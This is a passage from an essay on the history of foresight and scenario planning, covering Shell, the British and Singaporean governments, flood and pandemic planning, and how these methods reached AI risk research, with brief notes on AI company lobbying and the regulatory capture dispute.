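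Lobbying by AI companies fits the pattern less well, because several of them have asked for regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company helped pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and a similar law in Illinois in early 2026. These laws mainly require AI companies to be open about their safety work. In June 2026 he argued that this was no longer enough, and that the government should require tests of frontier AI, as it does for aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

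OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified preemption, under which federal law would override state law, "far more fully" than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Companies reasonably object to having to follow many different state laws. But if Congress enacted preemption first, the state rules could disappear before anyone had built the federal tests meant to replace them.

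### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough control over its regulators, or over the writing of its rules, to make them serve its own interests. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

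Sacks had already given several of his reasons. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He told CBS News that safety was the developers' responsibility and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In October he attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier AI, and he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

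His point about small companies is serious. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. A fixed threshold also catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run at the threshold costs $30 million today and the price halves every two years, it will cost less than $1 million in ten years. But legislators can fix this without giving up on regulation, by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenues above $500 million.

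The argument about slowing down voluntarily is weaker. Anthropic cannot make its competitors slow down too, so it has a reason to want rules that bind everyone, as does an oil company that would lose sales by cutting production alone. Such rules would also bind Anthropic, and it would be odd for a company that wanted only to protect its lead to request a power to block training. Anthropic might still gain overall, because it already employs people who can run the tests and could satisfy an inspector more easily than a newcomer could.

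Sacks is right that a company can do some things without waiting for a law. Anthropic could observe its proposed 60-day wait now and invite others to match it. In a September 2026 letter, legislators asked AI companies to agree immediately on a common pace that third parties could verify, but said this should not replace government action (New York State Assembly, 2026).

People can also share Sacks's suspicion but reject his conclusion. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that AI needs regulation, but that designing it should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. This seems the better response to the conflict of interest. If the problem is companies' influence over the rules, Congress should have independent experts choose the tests and thresholds. Leaving safety to the developers, as Sacks prefers, would give the same companies even more control.

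### Is this issues management?

Nobody seems to have documented an AI company taking its methods from Chase or his followers, whether through a citation, a member of staff or an institution. The similarity between issues management and AI companies' work on risk is that in both, a company learns early about a harm it might cause and also tries to influence the rules about it. Some of the lobbyists and public relations staff at AI companies probably learned issues management in training, but that would explain how the companies lobby, not how they came to study dangerous capabilities. The shared practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact is also poor evidence of borrowing, since engineers and insurers do it too.

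## How did governments take up foresight, and what is their record?

Two governments certainly took scenario planning from Shell. Shell employees brought it to the British Cabinet Office in the early 1970s, and officials from Singapore later went to Shell to learn it. Much other government foresight work has different origins. The results are uneven. One British study helped win money for flood defences, but British officials spent fifteen years preparing for a pandemic and were not ready for the one that came.

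### Shell's people in Whitehall

After winning the 1970 election, Edward Heath set up a Cabinet Office think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff. Its head was Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director. Turnbull found in government archives that Rothschild's staff of twelve to twenty included Tony Fish, a Shell chemist, and later Ian Read, whom Shell had lent to the government.

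In autumn 1971 Rothschild and Shell chairman David Barran warned Heath to expect "a major world energy crisis" in ten to twenty-five years. The Treasury and the trade department thought oil would get cheaper as companies found new fields and got more out of old ones. That November Rothschild wrote a briefing on how higher oil prices would affect the pound. The trade department was preparing its own energy study, so Heath worried that the briefing would confuse ministers and set it aside.

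Heath did let Rothschild's team write a full report, which it finished in May 1973, five months before the embargo. The team described three futures. In EASY, the price of oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75. In SCARCE it reached $6, and in CRISIS $9. The real price soon rose to about $11, higher than in any of the three, but CRISIS was closer than the highest price Shell's planners had given that January, $6.15. The team wanted the government to stop closing coal mines, make power stations able to burn either coal or oil, and charge customers what electricity cost.

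The trade department still expected cheaper oil. George Corti, a Treasury economist, objected that letting energy prices rise would not secure future supplies and would weaken the government's control over long-term investment. Keeping the mines open would also strengthen the miners' union, which Heath was fighting. In any case, five months was not enough time to convert power stations. On 6 December 1973, with the embargo under way, Shell's head of planning came to Whitehall to explain the scenarios. He later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. Heath put industry on a three-day week in January and lost the election in February.

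The team's warning was fairly accurate, but it had almost no effect on what the government did before the crisis. Some of the team's ideas stayed in use after Heath left office. In April 1974 Labour's energy secretary, Eric Varley, used the team's estimate that burning 10 per cent less fuel would save Britain £600 million a year and announced that households would pay 15 per cent more for electricity.

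Turnbull's account also gives governments a reason to be careful with experts borrowed from companies. Shell feared that countries short of oil would regulate or nationalise the industry. It encouraged them to save energy instead, which was sensible advice but also suited Shell.

### Singapore's system

In the 1980s Peter Ho, an official in Singapore's Ministry of Defence who later led the civil service, wrote a paper proposing that the ministry try scenario planning as Shell practised it. The method suited the ministry, which plans its purchases ten to fifteen years ahead. *Conversations for the Future* (2011), an official history by Singapore's Public Service Division, records that officials then visited Shell's planning group in London, that some worked there for a time, and that Singapore joined Global Business Network, Peter Schwartz's consultancy. For a long time Singapore was the only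 country among the network's corporate members. Its officials learned the terms "predetermined elements" and "critical uncertainties".

This is about as clear as evidence of borrowing gets, because people, an institution and some unusual vocabulary all lead back to Shell.

Singapore's government approved scenario planning for general use in 1993 and moved the work to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995. Ministers already paid attention to geopolitics and the economy, so the first national scenarios, in 1997, dealt with society. "Hotel Singapore" described a rich, cosmopolitan city whose citizens felt no more attached to it than guests do to a hotel. In "A Home Divided", people identified strongly with their own communities and only weakly with the nation. From 1997 ministries had to review their strategies against the scenarios, and planners later worked with the finance ministry to connect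 this work to the budget.

Several shocks followed that the scenarios had not covered, including the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. Each round of national scenarios took about two years, with little chance to update it along the way. Ho concluded that scenario planning tends to extend existing trends in a straight line, and so misses sudden breaks.

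This criticism is strange, because Wack developed the method in response to Shell managers who expected "more of the same", and its best-known scenarios were about a sudden break. Ho may have been describing how Singapore used it. Still, two or three stories about national identity, however well written, will not help anyone foresee a banking crisis or a virus.

In 2004 Singapore added the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, a set of computer tools to find weak signals in large amounts of data. One inspiration was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to search many databases at once, which the US Congress had stopped funding in 2003 over privacy concerns. Also in 2004, Singaporean officials tried to list the risks facing the whole government. The list showed so many connections between risks that some senior decision-makers called it an incomprehensible "spaghetti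 bowl", and later versions covered only risks that could threaten the country as a whole.

The Centre for Strategic Futures has combined these approaches since 2009. It asks senior officials to rank emerging issues by impact, likelihood and how much they would surprise government agencies. The last criterion is useful because ministries need little help spotting issues they all already follow. The centre also keeps watching issues that the officials ranked low, in case the officials share a blind spot.

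In 2015, Singapore moved its Centre for Strategic Futures to a new group that also does strategic planning, according to a timeline from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2019). One official now directs both the centre and the planning team (Centre for Strategic Futures, *Who We Are*). Corporate scanning units often failed because they had weak ties to planners, and Singapore has largely avoided that problem.

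Singapore's officials clearly use foresight, but it is hard to tell whether it improves results. The official history comes from the people who ran the system, and it gives no example of a scenario leading to a better decision. Singapore's Public Service Division openly credits the country's experience of SARS for its quick response to swine flu in 2009, and calls crises "an expensive way" to correct mistaken beliefs.

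The evidence from Covid-19 is also mixed. Few people in Singapore died of it in 2020, but the virus spread through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, who accounted for more than nine in ten of that year's recorded infections. Singapore was also rich, had built hospitals for infectious diseases after SARS, and many of those infected were young, so nobody can say how much its scanning contributed to the low death toll.

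### Britain's foresight bodies

The British government's Foresight programme, which began in 1994, owed more to Japan than to Shell. Two researchers at the University of Sussex, John Irvine and Ben Martin, had studied how Japan chose its research priorities, partly by surveying thousands of experts with the Delphi method. British ministers wanted something similar and set up panels of scientists and industrialists, who ran a large Delphi survey of their own. The programme's connection to Shell's planners was mainly a shared origin at RAND, where Delphi was developed.

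In 2002 the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, relaunched the programme around a few large studies, each on a single subject such as flooding. The Horizon Scanning Centre was set up a couple of years later to search more widely. It commissioned nearly 250 short papers on possible developments over the next fifty years. One of them considered whether robots might claim legal rights.

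Shell's influence is easier to see in the Futures Toolkit, a manual for civil servants that the Government Office for Science published in 2017. Transport officials deciding whether to widen a motorway, for example, could use it to interview experts, build a two-axis grid from the forces that will affect traffic, and test the plan in each of the four scenarios. The interviews use seven questions, the first of which asks what people would want to know from someone who had seen the future. Planners usually trace these questions to Shell, which had adapted earlier American ones. But the grid follows the version of scenario planning that Schwartz popularised, not the method that Wack settled on.

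By 2012 many departments had people doing this work. Jeremy Heywood, who as Cabinet Secretary was the prime minister's most senior official, asked Jon Day to review it. Day, who chaired the committee that oversees British intelligence assessments, described his findings to MPs in December 2013, as recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013). The main problem was that scanners often chose their own subjects, wrote for no particular reader and then threw the finished work "over the wall" to policymakers, with nobody following it up. Day had also expected a shortage of skills, but did not find one. The Ministry of Defence produced excellent studies of global trends, but most other departments did not know they existed. Day also passed on a senior academic's estimate that governments had tried to revive such work nine or ten times since the 1950s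 and had failed every time.

Day's remedy was to have groups of officials from different departments write papers of five or six pages for a committee under Heywood. The committee would challenge the papers and send weak ones back.

When MPs asked how much work the Horizon Scanning Centre did, Mark Walport, by then the chief scientific adviser, said that it had trained more than 100 officials in eighteen months and that over 530 people had used its online toolkit. He was not sure this was a useful measure, and he was right to doubt it, because someone can download a toolkit and never use it to make a decision.

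In May 2014 the MPs' chairman, Andrew Miller, called the new horizon scanning programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). All the new groups consisted of civil servants, and the programme had no web page. The committee admired the older Foresight studies and blamed their limited effect on the Government Office for Science being in the business department rather than at the centre of government.

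The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014) contains the government's reply. Ministers pointed out that more than 200 people from government, industry and universities had attended a symposium, and that outside bodies such as BP and the Royal Society had joined the group on emerging technologies. They had also merged the two central scanning teams in March. They promised to publish more, but refused to move the Government Office for Science or rename the programme.

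This partly answers the criticism about outsiders, but the reply is weaker on results. Its best example of influence was a study of countries restricting exports of their natural resources. The study led to a new group of senior officials, set up to act on the recommendations, which is a small step towards changing a policy.

A second committee of MPs soon asked the government to strengthen the scanning team. Civil Service World's *Whitehall should do more to plan long term, MPs say* quotes the committee's chairman, Bernard Jenkin, who wanted more systematic analysis of risks to support decisions on matters such as defence and infrastructure. By 2016, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning*, every department did some form of scanning, though that had already been largely true before Day's review.

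### Two American bodies

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies. Unlike Shell's planners, the office's analysts mostly studied the effects of particular technologies and set out Congress's choices. Members of both parties oversaw the office, and congressional committees asked for its reports, so it had the clear audience that Day found missing in Britain. But a new Republican majority wanted to cut spending and thought the reports took too long, and Congress closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year.

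The National Intelligence Council, which serves the head of the American intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report every four years from 1997. In 2003 it invited Ged Davis, a former head of scenarios at Shell, to discuss his methods with the people preparing the next one.

The 2008 edition warned that a new and highly contagious respiratory disease might start a pandemic by 2025, probably in a crowded place where people lived close to animals, as in parts of China. The council considered bird flu the most likely cause but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus. American officials had a published description of something very like Covid-19 more than eleven years in advance, but the United States was still short of tests and masks in 2020. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence closed the group that wrote the reports, accusing it of pursuing a political agenda.

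### The flooding study of 2004

British foresight practitioners often cite *Future Flooding*, which the Foresight programme published in April 2004, as their best result. About sixty experts spent two years on it. They combined four scenarios for British society with different amounts of climate change, and estimated the damage floods would do by the 2080s if the government kept its existing policies.

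Floods were then causing around £1 billion of damage a year. The experts estimated that this could rise to more than £20 billion in a future of fast economic growth and high emissions, partly because the country would have more wealth to lose. Damage rose far less in a future of slow growth and low emissions, but it rose in all four scenarios. A minister could therefore see a case for more spending without predicting which scenario would occur.

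The environment department paid for flood defences and had wanted the study, which one of its ministers sponsored. It drew on the results for a new flood strategy in 2005. In July 2007 the government promised to raise yearly flood spending in England from about £600 million to £800 million by 2010–11.

The study probably strengthened the department's case for the £200 million increase, but the government announced it one week after floods had devastated Hull and parts of Sheffield, which made the case urgent and would have put pressure on any government. After the 2010 election, a new government cut the budget to reduce its deficit, although nothing had made the experts' estimates less worrying. It found more money after the floods of early 2014. Spending seems to have depended on recent floods and the state of the public finances at least as much as on foresight.

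We know even less about whether the study reduced flood damage. In December 2013 the east coast had its biggest tidal surge since 1953, when the sea killed 307 people in England. The 2013 surge flooded fewer than 3,000 homes, but most of the credit belongs to better weather forecasts and to defences built before 2004. To judge the study, somebody would have to identify the defences Britain built because of it and estimate the damage they have prevented. It will be decades before anyone can check the estimates for the 2080s.

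### Sutherland's conservation scan

William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, has organised an annual search for little-known threats and opportunities for wildlife since 2009. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) explains the procedure, which adapts the Delphi method.

Twenty participants asked their colleagues for ideas and each proposed at least two issues, giving 81 in total. At least 369 people contributed. The participants privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000, giving high scores to those that were both little known and likely to matter. The organisers turned the scores into rankings, averaged them and kept 35 issues. They added four that they had left out by mistake and four that participants wanted to reconsider, which made 43. Two people other than its proposer then looked into each issue. At a meeting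 in Cambridge, an issue's proposer could not be among the first three people to discuss it. Everyone then scored the issues again in private, and the top fifteen went into the published scan.

Using rankings stops one enthusiast from deciding the result. Suppose one participant gives microplastics 900 and seaweed farming 100, while two others give microplastics 500 and seaweed farming 520. Microplastics wins on average score, 633 to 380, but seaweed farming wins on rankings because two of the three people put it first. But the first participant may be the only one who knows about microplastics, so the group discusses each issue before the final vote.

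Ten years after its first scan, Sutherland's group checked what had become of the fifteen topics in it. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely known and had wide effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

That seems a good result for a list of things that few conservationists had heard of. But the scanners graded their own work and could have applied "moderate" generously. They could make the test much stronger by also checking the issues they had rejected. In the 2014 scan, participants left out 66 of the 81 issues. If those went on to matter as often as the published fifteen, the voting would have added nothing. Sutherland and colleagues suggest another useful measure, the share of important new issues that a scan missed.

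The 2014 list was mixed. It included the danger that fossil fuel companies would lose much of their value if governments kept their climate promises, a danger central bankers were discussing publicly by 2015. It also included carbon solar cells, which converted about 1 per cent of sunlight into electricity and have not become a serious rival to silicon.

There is some evidence that officials used the scans. The 2012 list mentioned "sterile farming", in which farmers clear away wild plants and animals to keep crops free of germs. Sutherland and colleagues report that American regulators, who were working on new food safety rules, learned partly from the scan that the practice could harm wildlife. Their source is a personal communication from one person, and they don't say how the rules changed. Conservation organisations have also become more involved with most of the topics in the first scan,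 but they might have done so anyway. Marine biologists, for instance, were publishing research on microplastics five years before the scan included the topic.

The scan is at least cheap. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) puts its budget at £9,000 a year, and the organisers often spent less. That figure excludes participants' time, but at that price one useful warning could pay for many years of scanning.

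Other fields have copied the procedure. Twenty-seven people from science, industry, policy and security used it for *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* in 2017, and fourteen South African specialists used it for *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. The South African team compared the procedure with automated searches like Singapore's. Automated searches cover more material, but experts can report things that nobody has put online or that don't yet have a name to search for.

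### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his department told him that there was a 3 per cent chance of a pandemic in any year, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. A yearly chance of 3 per cent means a chance of about 26 per cent over ten years.

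Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nevertheless concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, found that the government's risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease. The numbers below are from 2019, and the empty boxes show what officials left out:

| | Limited outbreak | Pandemic |
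|---|---|---|
| **Influenza** | No scenario | 820,000 deaths |
| **Another new disease** | 200 deaths | No scenario |

The scenario for a new disease used data from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Officials assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the new disease, so they had no plan for doing it on a large scale. In the influenza scenario, they assumed that half the population would fall ill whatever the government did. They therefore planned how to cope with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, belonged in the empty box at the bottom right.

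A morphological analysis with only two factors would have exposed the gap. Someone might still have dismissed that combination as too unlikely, but they would have had to write down why.

Several people had noticed parts of the problem. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that planners would treat a worst-case scenario as a prediction. In October 2013 Walport wrote to Prime Minister David Cameron that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He made similar points twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote that the method did not properly capture how one risk could set off another. Health officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016.

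None of these people predicted Covid-19, and most of their advice was about method. But they did identify real weaknesses, and they wrote them down before the pandemic, so they could not have relied on hindsight.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, gave the best defence. She told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, that Britain relied on adapting general preparations to whatever happened, and that her staff lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. Experts across the West had also agreed that influenza was the biggest danger, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Some government departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

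Hallett rightly rejected that last claim. SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people, so a more contagious one was an obvious possibility. Hammond's point about capacity is more reasonable, but one extra scenario would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake. British economic output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, or more than £40 billion a month.

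Adding the right scenario might not have been enough, because the government could still have neglected it. Earlier risk assessments referred to a national SARS plan, but the government could not produce one when the Inquiry asked for it, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. In Northern Ireland, the health department recorded in its 2018–19 risk register that services might be unable to cope with an emergency, but said it lacked the resources to do much about it.

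Hallett recommended that officials replace single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios, and consider how to prevent each emergency as well as live through it. The 2022 risk assessment already included more general pandemic scenarios. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK government announced a review of national resilience and said it had set up a single Cabinet committee on the subject.

### Why some warnings led to action

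Accuracy does not explain which warnings governments acted on. Rothschild's team came close to predicting the price of oil in 1973, and the National Intelligence Council described a pandemic much like Covid-19, but neither government prepared in time. The flooding study had more effect than either of these warnings, although nobody yet knows whether its estimates are right.

Foresight had more influence when someone with a budget had already asked the question. The environment department wanted to know how much to spend on flood defences, and the American regulators who heard about sterile farming were already writing rules. Walport's warnings reached the prime minister, but nobody had to respond with a plan or money. *Long-term strategic planning in government*, by SOIF, a group that trains officials in foresight, argues that weak demand for foresight is a bigger problem for governments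 than a lack of supply. SOIF sells foresight, so it may be biased towards blaming demand, but Day had found much the same thing from inside the government.

Being close to the centre of government seems to matter less than the MPs on the science committee thought. The flooding study came from an office outside the centre and still influenced policy. The unit that prepared the flawed pandemic assessments was in the Cabinet Office, where the MPs wanted to put the Government Office for Science.

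The flooding study also recommended spending more on defences, which made sense in every scenario, so ministers could be fairly sure of not regretting it. Rothschild's proposals were harder to accept, because keeping coal mines open would have looked wasteful if oil had become cheaper, as the Treasury expected.

Disasters moved governments more than any study did. Britain promised more money for flood defences after Hull flooded, and Singapore took pandemics seriously after SARS. Foresight is still useful after a disaster, because the government needs to know what to spend its money on. When Hull flooded in 2007, Britain's environment department had three years of work on flooding ready. In March 2020, by contrast, British ministers had a pandemic strategy from 2011 that was written for influenza, and they had to work out how to trace and isolate millions of people while the virus was spreading.

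## By what routes did foresight methods reach the people who study AI risk?

The British government took the most direct route by applying a foresight manual it already had, and it documented doing so. In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. According to *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the Office combined workshops from its manual, the Futures Toolkit, with a "General Morphological Analysis". It also organised the scenarios around "critical uncertainties", a term that Singapore's officials had learned from Shell.

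Corporate planners supplied only part of that method, though. The two-axis grid in the Toolkit follows Schwartz, but the Office had five factors to combine, too many for a grid, so it relied on morphological analysis. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed that technique in the 1940s to work through possible designs for jet engines, and Swedish defence researchers later applied it to policy.

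The officials who did this work were also foresight specialists taking up a new subject, rather than AI risk researchers deciding to use foresight. More than thirty experts from industry and universities contributed to the scenarios, so some AI researchers at least saw the method in use. The AI Security Institute went further by helping to produce the 2026 scenarios.

### RAND's case for scenarios

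RAND, Kahn's old employer, now has a centre for AI and security. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), by four of the centre's researchers, reviews attempts to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here mainly means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The report advises governments to treat the forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around".

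A point estimate is a single figure, such as AGI in 2035. The researchers think such figures are too fragile to plan around. Rewording a question can move experts' answers by a decade or more, and no AGI forecast has yet come due to show who is good at making them. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The planners ask whether the war is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready. Officials also need more than a probability to decide what to do. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, they still need to know how a new law or treaty would change that chance, or what would follow from it.

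Sarma and colleagues then sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models would be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, but aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes soon. For such policies, they recommend choosing in advance which observable events would prompt a rethink, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects without help.

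They concede that money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on a present one, and that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. They also warn against treating the chosen events as automatic triggers, since AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little.

Their argument works best for policies that are useful in every scenario. Suppose a retraining programme costs $10 billion and would save $50 billion if AGI arrived by 2035, but nothing otherwise. The programme is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above one in five. If experts' estimates range from 5 to 50 per cent, the decision depends on whose estimate is right, which writing scenarios will not settle.

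The evidence does not establish a direct inheritance from Kahn, although all this sounds like Kahn and Wack, and Kahn also worked at RAND. Sarma and colleagues begin their history of AI forecasting with the mathematician Alan Turing and mention neither Kahn nor Shell. They do recommend assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. Planners using it list the assumptions that a plan relies on, then choose signposts that would show one of them failing. But they cite a 2023 article on AI from the journal *Futures* for this method, not RAND's own manuals. The best grade for this route is common ancestry. Kahn's scenarios, which Shell adapted, came from American defence planning, and so did the comparison with Taiwan that RAND's present researchers make.

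The report's wording is poor evidence of the team's influences because language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting from the lead researcher's outlines. The researchers revised the drafts and checked every citation, because the models sometimes invented references. A model trained on a vast amount of text could reproduce one of Kahn's ideas even if nobody on the team had read him, or omit him from a history where a human author would have included him.

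### People who changed fields

Duncan Cass-Beggs brought foresight to AI risk by changing jobs. He led the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit from 2016 to 2022 and now runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. At CIGI he co-wrote *AI National Security Scenarios*. Before he joined the OECD, Angela Wilkinson, the former Shell planner who co-wrote *Living in the Futures*, had advised it on foresight.

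While Cass-Beggs still headed the unit, it held a closed workshop where OECD staff questioned leading AI technologists about future risks. Notes from the OECD (2023) describe it as part of an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks". The unit also helps run the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures (OECD, 2024). One of the group's three chairs is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of AI. Another, Michael Schönstein, headed strategic foresight at a German ministry when the group began, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023).

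Some people have worked in both fields at once. According to the OECD's *WIPS AI Foresight Session Summary* (2023), a RAND researcher moderated a panel on AI foresight. The speakers included Schönstein, head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, and Hamish Hobbs, who was advising both the OECD's foresight unit and Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

Foresight staff and AI risk researchers do meet, but a shared panel does not show that Russell, for instance, changed how he studies AI. Cass-Beggs's scenarios are better evidence of influence, because he used a foresight method in a job devoted to AI risk.

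AI risk researchers have also learned about corporate foresight without adopting it. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, one of the oldest organisations in the field, paid for a review of forecasting and related subjects. The reviewer read Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* and tentatively concluded that scenario planning was useful, though hard to test. The institute's research in the following years was mostly mathematical and showed no obvious influence from Schwartz.

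### Cambridge's scans and the malicious use report

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats that could end civilisation or humanity, adopted a foresight method. Its researchers led the 2017 scan of emerging issues in biological engineering, which used the procedure from William Sutherland's conservation scans and which Sutherland co-wrote. The centre led another scan of the same field in 2020.

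These are clear cases of borrowing, but both scans were about biology, and the centre got the method from conservation science. Sutherland had adapted it from Delphi, which began at RAND. The centre's scans therefore share an origin with corporate foresight, though the method did not reach the centre through a company.

The centre's best-known early work on AI drew on other sources. In February 2017 one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, and Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute led a workshop on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by 26 authors from universities, campaign groups and companies, came out of that workshop. It looks about five years ahead and includes short scenarios. In one, assassins hide a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same model a finance ministry uses. The robot joins the ministry's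 own robots and explodes when it recognises the minister's face.

Like the risk scenarios in the EU's Code, this story follows one danger to one harm and does not describe a whole future world. Security specialists write such stories to find the point at which a defender could have stopped the attacker. The paper recommended that AI researchers import good practice from fields with more experience of technologies that can do both good and harm, with computer security as the leading example. From that field it took red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and rules for disclosing a flaw privately so that its owner can fix it before criminals hear of it.

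### OpenAI's futurists

In February 2026 OpenAI appointed Joshua Achiam "chief futurist". In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he described his background in AI safety research, introduced a colleague who was a physicist from the American national laboratories, and promised to study "what can go wrong" as well as what could go right. He named no foresight method or tradition. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that he took the title when the company broke up the seven-person team he had led. He had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

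OpenAI then gave a similar-sounding job to Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy. He leads its Strategic Futures team, which works on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball says the work includes "proposals for legislation", as quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*. Despite its name, the team sounds closer to Howard Chase's issues management than to Shell's scenario planning, though nobody has documented a link to either.

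The announcement of Achiam's job contains one stronger resemblance to Wack's thinking. In it, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote that seeing early how widely the possible futures differ may help a country more than an exact prediction. But Baker had been a senior official at the Pentagon, where planners have used scenarios since Kahn's time, so she may not have got the idea from a company.

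### Choosing foresight methods for impact assessment

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs and the University of Melbourne deliberately borrowed foresight methods for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026). They wanted methods that would help a team list the possible benefits and harms of an AI product. They collected 30 structured methods from the Millennium Project (an international network of futurists), the United Nations Futures Lab and the British government. They then dropped any that did not deal with future implications, suited only narrow settings, could not be applied to a product, or did not help people generate or narrow down ideas.

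Six methods remained, including Delphi and SWOT, the list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats that many companies draw up. Scenario planning was not among them. Govers and colleagues chose the Futures Wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn invented in 1971, and Empathy Mapping, in which a team imagines what a particular kind of person would see, hear, think and feel.

To use a Futures Wheel, a team writes a change in the middle of a page and asks what would happen next. If the change is "companion chatbots become common", the first ring of consequences might include "lonely people talk to them every day". The second could add "some of them see their friends less", and the third "when a company shuts its chatbot down, its users have nobody to turn to". The team adds a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. It can then propose a precaution, such as several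 months' notice before a shutdown.

The researchers tried both methods in ten workshops with 54 people. They mainly asked whether an AI assistant improved the brainstorming, and found that it did when the subject was a companion chatbot but not when it was a system that allocates kidneys to patients. This result is little evidence of whether the Futures Wheel finds harms that a team would otherwise miss. The study is still a clear case of adoption, because the researchers named their sources and followed the steps. But they studied particular products, not the catastrophic risks that concern most AI risk analysts.

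### The rival ancestors

The fear that people could lose control of AI came from philosophical argument, not from scanning or scenario workshops. Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make human extinction an academic subject with a paper in 2002, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide audience to the danger from AI.

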